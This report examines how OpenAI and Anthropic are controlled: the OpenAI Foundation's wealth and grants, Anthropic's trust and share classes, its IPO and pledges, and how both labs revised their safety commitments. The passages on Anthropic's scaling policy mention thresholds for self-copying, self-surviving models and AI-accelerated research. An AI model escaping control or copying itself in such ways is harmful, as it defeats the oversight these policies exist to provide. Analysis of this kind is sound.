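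The critics also list directors' outside investments. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned stakes. Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs one of OpenAI's partner companies. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A stake proves a conflict of interest, but showing that anyone abused it would require knowing who approved the deals and whether the terms were fair. A US House committee is investigating.

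The California attorney general's office is investigating the summer's safety incident, so its oversight of OpenAI goes beyond the meetings the company agreed to. It is much harder to establish how the safety committee used its powers before the incident, because OpenAI does not publish the committee's decisions.

### The richest charity in America

The OpenAI charity was small until 2025. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the new company took over most of its staff, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it had one employee and $14 million in net assets, received $4,433 in donations, and gave away $7.6 million.

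At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's assets were worth about $167 billion, more than those of any other American charity. The figure comes from a tax return that The New York Times obtained and reported on 1 December 2026, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion was stock in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, presumably the warrant whose value OpenAI had not previously disclosed. OpenAI's valuation has risen a lot since then, so the Foundation's wealth has probably risen too.

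Its giving has grown too, from a very low base. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 0.025% of its assets at the end of that year. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first large round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money". The Foundation had pledged $25 billion without setting a schedule, but in March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on health research, AI's risks and its effects on jobs, among other things. It has kept to that schedule. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million.

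The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. It is therefore exempt from the rule that American private foundations must generally pay out 5% of their assets each year, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion. Paying out that much would also be difficult in practice, because the Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of shares in a company that has not yet gone public.

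Some of the Foundation's new staff link it to effective altruism, the movement that helped fund OpenAI in 2017. Jacob Trefethen, who heads its life sciences work, came from Coefficient Giving. But Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the programme on AI resilience. That programme ought to support research into the dangers of AI models, including OpenAI's, and Zaremba may find it uncomfortable to fund research that embarrasses the company.

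Catherine Bracy, of the nonprofit TechEquity, described the Foundation as "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". During the Musk case, OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, to look for ties to Musk. Some of them saw this as intimidation. However, the Foundation gave PICO California, a community network in the coalition, $450,000 with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. The network said it would keep pressing the Foundation to do more.

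Taylor argues that the arrangement aligns the two sides, because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation can give away. That is true of grants, but the Foundation must also restrain the company when success and the mission conflict, and any restraint that lowers the share price makes the Foundation poorer. Even $167 billion in good grants might not make up for one very harmful release. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, cautions that people tend to look at the money when an equally important question is whether OpenAI's products serve humanity.

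OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. A listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell shares, and Eyes on OpenAI wants it to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors if it sold ordinary stock, but other shareholders could remove those directors more easily. If its holding fell from 26% to 10%, removing a director against its wishes would require about 74% of the stock held by others, down from about 90%.

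## Who controls Anthropic and where its founders' wealth is pledged

Anthropic's founders let a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company elect some of its directors, rather than placing a charity above it. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the founders also gave themselves a majority of the votes on ordinary matters. Both arrangements protect Anthropic from outside investors, but the trustees and the founders could oppose each other.

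### Why Anthropic created a trust

Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors may weigh stockholders' returns against the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, Anthropic argued that this was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and directors often receive part of their pay in stock.

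The argument rests on externalities, which are the good or bad effects of a deal on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect what they give and get, but the victims of an attack that an AI model made possible never had that chance. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large and the law to lag behind the technology, so it wanted some directors to answer to people other than investors.

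This is a good argument for an outside check, but it doesn't establish who should provide it. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews, and the public had no say.

### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the company's first investment documents in 2021. Two years later Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, which has almost no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe its structure in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years.

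Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must serve an aim (here, the same one as the company's), whereas most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries. It is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They can also request any information they reasonably need, but the company may withhold it to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

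Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in extreme situations, not in everyday business. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test a new model carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, a spokesperson told TheWrap for its 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and the listing did not change this, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* But a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, so trustees who wanted a new one could elect directors who agreed with them.

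The trust's founding documents allow three ways of changing it. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The majority required grows over time, on the theory that the stakes will rise and the design will need less correction.

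Critics focused on the stockholders' power to act alone. The AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted in 2024 that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the required majorities. Amazon and Google might own enough stock to make a supermajority easy to reach. Trustees who knew this might avoid upsetting investors even if they never used their power. The post inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details would look bad. Longterm Wiki (2026), which uses an AI model to check its entries, says one of two alternative thresholds was 75% of certain votes until November 2025. If that is right, and the founders and staff then held more than a quarter of those votes, investors could not have used that route without some of their votes.

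The same post expressed suspicion of a clause that lets the company and long-standing stockholders enforce the trust. This seems less worrying, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so somebody else must be able to make the trustees follow the rules. Still, only the company and those stockholders have this right, not the public.

### From safety researchers to statesmen

Of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny knew the most about AI risk, and both had left by April 2024. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined (CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*). Robinson's departure ended the trust's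 most direct link to effective altruism, though Neil Buddy Shah, formerly of GiveWell, is still its chairman.

Cuéllar soon left the trust. By late October 2026, the trustees were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The fifth seat was vacant.

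None of the four is an alignment researcher. In mid-2026, before Stubbs joined, the business ethics professor Kingston thought the trustees represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well. He noted that Bernanke had at least endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger thezvi similarly describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

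The trust's main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may do that better than researchers would. Bernanke argued when he joined that AI's effects would depend partly on the institutions built around it (Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). But the trustees would matter most in a dispute over whether a model was too dangerous, and without their own expertise they would rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

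### Five kinds of share

Before the listing, Anthropic reorganised its stock into five classes. The table combines the descriptions in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and by thezvi.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but only 49.9% of ordinary votes in total | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of ordinary votes | None |
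| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's charitable fund | Almost none | Yes |

Class F is a single share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. Any four of them can therefore direct a majority of Anthropic's ordinary votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Four founders together own about 970 million ordinary shares, almost as many as investors bought in the IPO. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

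The founders' 50.1% does not shrink if Anthropic issues more stock or if they give their own shares away. It lapses some time after the number of remaining founders falls below three. The Los Angeles Times reported a delay of about three years in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, but Fortune reported 90 days. Once it lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder because a buyer can't replace the whole board at once.

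According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who pledge shares therefore have more say than colleagues who keep theirs, but only on special matters.

In the prospectus, Anthropic called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times says the arrangement spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Musk dominates. Persuading four people to abandon a purpose should be harder than persuading one, although two of the seven are siblings and some have known one another for more than a decade. Each founder also owns a fortune in Anthropic stock, a financial interest the trustees don't have.

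### Seven seats and who can block whom

The trustees are supposed to elect at least four of Anthropic's seven directors. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that they had reached that majority, more than a year before the deadline. Five weeks later Jay Kreps, whom the trustees had appointed, stepped down. As of mid-2026, Kingston had seen no timetable for replacing him.

| Seat | Position | Who elects it |
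|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | Trust |
| Vacated by Jay Kreps in May 2026 | | Trust |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic, chair of the board | Disputed |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Disputed |

Hastings, Narasimhan and Kreps were only three directors, so Anthropic must have been counting a fourth to reach a majority in April. Kingston first assumed it was Liddell, who had joined in February. However, Anthropic had credited the trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings but not Liddell, and Kingston later thought the fourth was more likely Daniela Amodei. After reading the prospectus, thezvi also described one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others.

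If Daniela Amodei occupies one of the trust's seats, a founder holds part of the majority that is meant to check the founders. At most three of the seven directors would then be independent appointees of the trust, even after the trustees replace Kreps. The trustees could presumably remove her, unless special terms apply to her seat, but they would be removing the company's president from its board.

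The founders have enough votes to fill the board seats that the trustees do not control and to defeat any ordinary proposal from other stockholders, but they can't vote on the directors the trust elects. Both the board and the stockholders would normally have to approve a sale of the company, so either the founders or a united majority of trust-elected directors could stop one. That majority could also dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders could not prevent this with their ordinary votes.

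In thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Critics in 2024 feared that Amazon, Google and other investors would neutralise the trust, but since the listing the more serious threat has come from inside the company. The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear what would happen if trustees lost faith in the founders and used their board majority to change course.

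Anthropic's defenders say that its structure avoids the weaknesses that OpenAI's board exposed in 2023. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could happen there too. She told TheWrap that the founders wanted the company to be stable.

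OpenAI's staff reversed Altman's dismissal by threatening to resign. At Anthropic, the founders and employees could get the same result by voting, without risking the company's survival. The trustees therefore can't win a dispute with the founders unless enough employees support them or stay neutral, which makes the trust a weaker check on popular founders than on investors.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, so its nominating committee doesn't have to be independent. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, which gives her a role in choosing directors. Narasimhan and Liddell make up a separate committee on safety and risk.

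### The flotation and the prospectus

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and trading began the next day. Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX first raised in its June flotation, though SpaceX's total reached $86 billion after its underwriters bought extra shares (Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*). Anthropic received about $79.4 billion and existing stockholders received the rest, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder planned to sell about $260 million of stock, so the founders must have received nearly all of the stockholders' portion.

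The shares sold were about 5% of the company. At the offer price, the company was valued at $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. In a separate deal, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology firms were to buy roughly $26 billion of non-voting stock (International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*).

In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". It might delay or abandon business opportunities for its public purpose. It added that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other stockholders (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*). It also said it could not assure investors that it would achieve its public purpose.

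Such warnings mainly protect Anthropic legally, because investors who knew of a risk when they bought will find it harder to sue over it later. They allow Anthropic to sacrifice profit but don't require it to. Thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that it shows Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models unless its competitors do too.

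Anthropic's contracts may restrict it more than its stockholders can. It has committed to spend about $900 billion on chips, computing capacity and data centres by 2045, including more than $70 billion over the next twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, which would not cover the coming year's commitments. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and has raised much more since. But whoever controls the board will have to keep the company growing to meet these commitments.

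### What the founders have promised to give away

All seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity in Anthropic. Each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, for a total of about 1.70 billion, according to figures Financial Express took from the amended prospectus.

At $83 a share, these holdings, about 9.4% of the company, were worth $141 billion, and 80% of them were worth $113 billion. Rounding the founders' stake up to 10% gives the higher figures of $150 billion and $120 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* gives $112 billion, which is 80% of the holdings after subtracting the stock the founders planned to sell in the IPO.

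All of these figures may be too high. The prospectus counts some options and restricted shares and, for Dario Amodei, shares he only votes on other people's behalf. By this count he has about $20 billion of stock, but Forbes puts his stake at $14.1 billion. If the others' holdings were overstated by as much, the pledge would be worth about $79 billion. The pledge's value also changes with the share price. It was about $132 billion at the first day's closing price, but by the following Tuesday the shares had fallen below the offer price.

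The pledge is voluntary and the founders can withdraw it, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic's founders have less reason than most to keep their money, because each would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80% at the offer price. They also wouldn't lose control by donating stock, since their Class F votes don't depend on how much they own.

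### Employees' pledges and the company's fund

Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, and about half of employees take part, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Stock To A New 'Public Benefit' Fund*. American donors who want to give stock before choosing a cause often use a donor-advised fund. They permanently give the shares to a charity that manages the fund, take a tax deduction, and later recommend where the money should go. Such a gift binds the donor much more firmly than a pledge does, but the law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

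In October 2026 Anthropic itself also promised to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the offer price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline (The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). The fund might give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using it for lobbying or political donations.

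The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, explains in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that Anthropic will therefore keep control of decisions and that any openness will be voluntary. The fund will not be subject to the payout rule for private foundations, and it will not have to file public tax returns as they do. Until the fund gives something away, Anthropic will only have moved its shares to a subsidiary.

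Anthropic says roughly a fifth of its shares will go to public purposes. The founders' pledge accounts for about 7.5% of the company and the fund for 5%. That leaves about 7.5%, or more than $100 billion at the offer price, for employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching gifts.

### Judging a future donor

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to effective altruist causes, but the amount could be very large by the movement's standards. In March 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever donated. At the offer price, the pledge was three times larger. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from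 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

Charities are already adjusting. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that his own donations will do more good now if the charities he supports are going to receive a lot of money next year. Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to change their programmes to suit whoever has money.

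This may be harmless for a charity that distributes bednets, but many AI-safety groups judge Anthropic as part of their work. They test its models, compare its safeguards with its competitors', and advise governments on laws that would bind it. A group that finds Anthropic's safeguards inadequate might offend people who could soon pay most of its budget. Even if those donors ask for nothing and wouldn't mind criticism, the group's director can't be sure of that and might hold back.

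The gifts' value also depends on Anthropic's share price. A safety law that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $11 billion. A group that hoped for some of that money would have a reason to oppose the law, or to favour a version that hurt OpenAI more. The group might not notice that the money was influencing its judgement. Even if it honestly concluded that Anthropic was the most careful laboratory, outsiders would have good reason to discount its opinion.

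Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares before giving, so that the size of the gift would not depend on Anthropic's later success. They could also let grant-makers with no ties to the company choose the recipients. Neither step would remove a recipient's gratitude or its hope of further gifts. Disclosure at least lets readers take these ties into account, and it is already common. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. NPR noted at the end of its report on the flotation that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.

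A safety group that refused all such money would be more credible but probably smaller, since few other donors have paid for this work. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so groups hoping for these shares have some months to decide what conditions to set.

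## What became of the safety promises

OpenAI and Anthropic have each made public promises about how much they would do for safety, how hard they would compete and when they would stop. Most are voluntary, and the company that made them can rewrite them. A rewritten promise may reflect mission drift, or it may mean the company tried something and found that it didn't work.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

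In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI meant to spread that amount over four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the following year, and doubled its use every year after that. It would use 1,500 units in four years, and the 20 it had promised would be 1.3% of them. The figures are invented, but a fast-growing laboratory could have kept the promise with a small share of its computing power.

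OpenAI apparently broke its promise of computing power for its Superalignment team. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. By then, ten months after announcing the team, OpenAI had disbanded it. TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that the shortage kept the team from doing its job properly. Leike resigned, complained publicly that he had struggled to get computing power, and joined Anthropic the same month.

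OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise, because it dedicated the computing power to the problem, not strictly to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute". But only OpenAI knows how much computing power other teams used on the problem. Unless they used a lot, this is the clearest case of drift in OpenAI's record on safety, because OpenAI chose the figure itself and then put the computing power to other uses.

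Anthropic has been vaguer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks. Since he gives no number, nobody can show that Anthropic has fallen short. Leike's move to Anthropic in 2024 suggested that it was the better place for safety research, but two years later it was losing safety researchers too. Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

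David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned with a similar complaint about the whole industry. Thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI's cultural problems are deeper than Anthropic's, but that even people at Anthropic underestimate how hard the problems are.

### Promises about racing

OpenAI's Charter promised to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI. Anthropic is the most obvious candidate, but OpenAI still competes with it. OpenAI decides when the promise applies, so this doesn't prove that it broke its word. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has ever seriously considered whether the promise applies.

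Anthropic's founders took a more modest position. In a joint interview in 2022, the Amodeis said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other labs, but needed models "reasonably close to state of the art" for its safety research. At first Anthropic acted accordingly. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and released it only after ChatGPT had come out.

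Some early backers took this for a firm policy. Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier, and at least one other person who spoke to Dario Amodei in 2022 understood that it would release only second-best models. Some Anthropic employees later described this as a rough strategy of the time, not an explicit commitment. Without a record of the conversations, no one can establish whether Amodei promised too much or his listeners misunderstood him. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed competitors' models on most standard tests, and later releases have also pushed the frontier.

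In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says his strategy has not changed but acknowledges "a real tension". He writes that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards safe practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a reply to his critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, he said he had learned repeatedly that being at the frontier is an advantage.

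Amodei's main example is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but it shows only that Anthropic has to attract good researchers, not that it needs the best model. Amodei says the effect also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

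Calvin had listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its in-house chip design team, and the 26% of its AI development tasks that Claude now leads. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. But according to thezvi, the core business plan in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), and Anthropic warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

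METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

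Anthropic has drifted from the position its founders described in the 2022 interview, even if its new strategy is better. Amodei's lesson about influence doesn't fully explain the change, because the founders could already see in 2022 that a leading company would have more influence. They wanted to hold back because of what leading would do to the race, and Amodei's essays suggest that this danger has grown.

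### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left the higher levels largely undefined.

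PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstrips its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic still described this in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

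The table gives the main changes since 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Dropped or weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automatic safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own; tests every three months (now six); fixed tests and safety margins | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
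| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Threshold for helping states develop weapons |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause alone; fixed lists of future safeguards | Safety roadmap; regular risk reports; some outside review; commitments that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | | Statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause; trustees can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; revised biological threshold |
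| 3.4, July 2026 | Access to unredacted risk reports for all staff with ordinary clearance | Public notice of redactions |

Most of the changes of October 2024 seem to reflect what Anthropic learned in the first year. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late and that in some tests it left out basic prompting techniques that might have shown the model to be more capable. It had also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It could learn these things only by running the tests, but it also responded to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed.

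The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time that same month, so it may also have found that it couldn't meet the original standard in time. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

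### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause alone

Anthropic (2026) said in February that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since RAND describes its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

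Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before ever having to pause because of it.

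*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The change affected future safeguards. For example, Anthropic now recommends a demanding RAND security level for the whole industry but does not promise to reach it alone.

Many critics objected that people had relied on the promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, Karnofsky defended the new version but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had been "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did that. The reader had been asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push capabilities forward, and the employees had pointed to the policy, whose central part Anthropic later withdrew, as the explicit commitment.

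In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some people concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. In a second post, thezvi calls the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company's judgement.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained those risks, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, where a promise to pause unilaterally would have mattered most.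 In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. If comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its trustees must approve the risk report.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. After reading METR's study, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In July Anthropic had clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. If Anthropic agreed with Cotra, it would have to arrange an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but it would not have to pause unless one of the two situations also applied.

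Anthropic was approaching a similar threshold when it rewrote the policy. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to be confident of this. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic knew when it dropped the promise that the promise might soon have consequences. The timing doesn't show that it changed the rules to avoid following them, since a rewrite of that size must have taken longer than two weeks.

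Anthropic did discover that its thresholds were ambiguous, which justified new tests but doesn't explain why it had to drop the pause commitment. When it was unsure about a model, it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and by its own account their cost was reasonable. The rest of its case is mostly about competitors, which it already had in 2023. The old policy required development to wait if the safeguards weren't ready, while the new one allows it to continue if rivals are also continuing. Anthropic's stated priorities have drifted, although it announced the change and gave its reasons.

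Anthropic's best reply is that its mission concerns the danger AI poses to the world, not just the danger from its own models. If the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, then staying there is faithful to the mission. This argument depends on Anthropic's influence over other companies, which has not been measured. The founders relied on the same influence when they left OpenAI.

The new policy offers more information instead. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It relies partly on its staff to object if the public version leaves out too much. Since July, however, it has only promised to show the full version to at least 200 of its roughly 5,300 employees, a count thezvi found in the prospectus. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share across such a large company. That may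 be true, but the restriction leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, also dates from 2023. The April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them, under the oversight of the board's safety committee.

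The same version allows OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would not do this lightly and would keep its own safeguards "a level more protective". The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) described the change as a response to commercial pressure. It also noted that 12 former employees had just argued in a brief for Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

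OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals' conduct ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI's clause is narrower in that it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals to behave badly. The clause weakened OpenAI's policy on paper, but it would show a change of priorities in practice only if OpenAI used it to justify weaker safeguards. In the summer of 2026, the framework instead gave OpenAI a reason to slow down.

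### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

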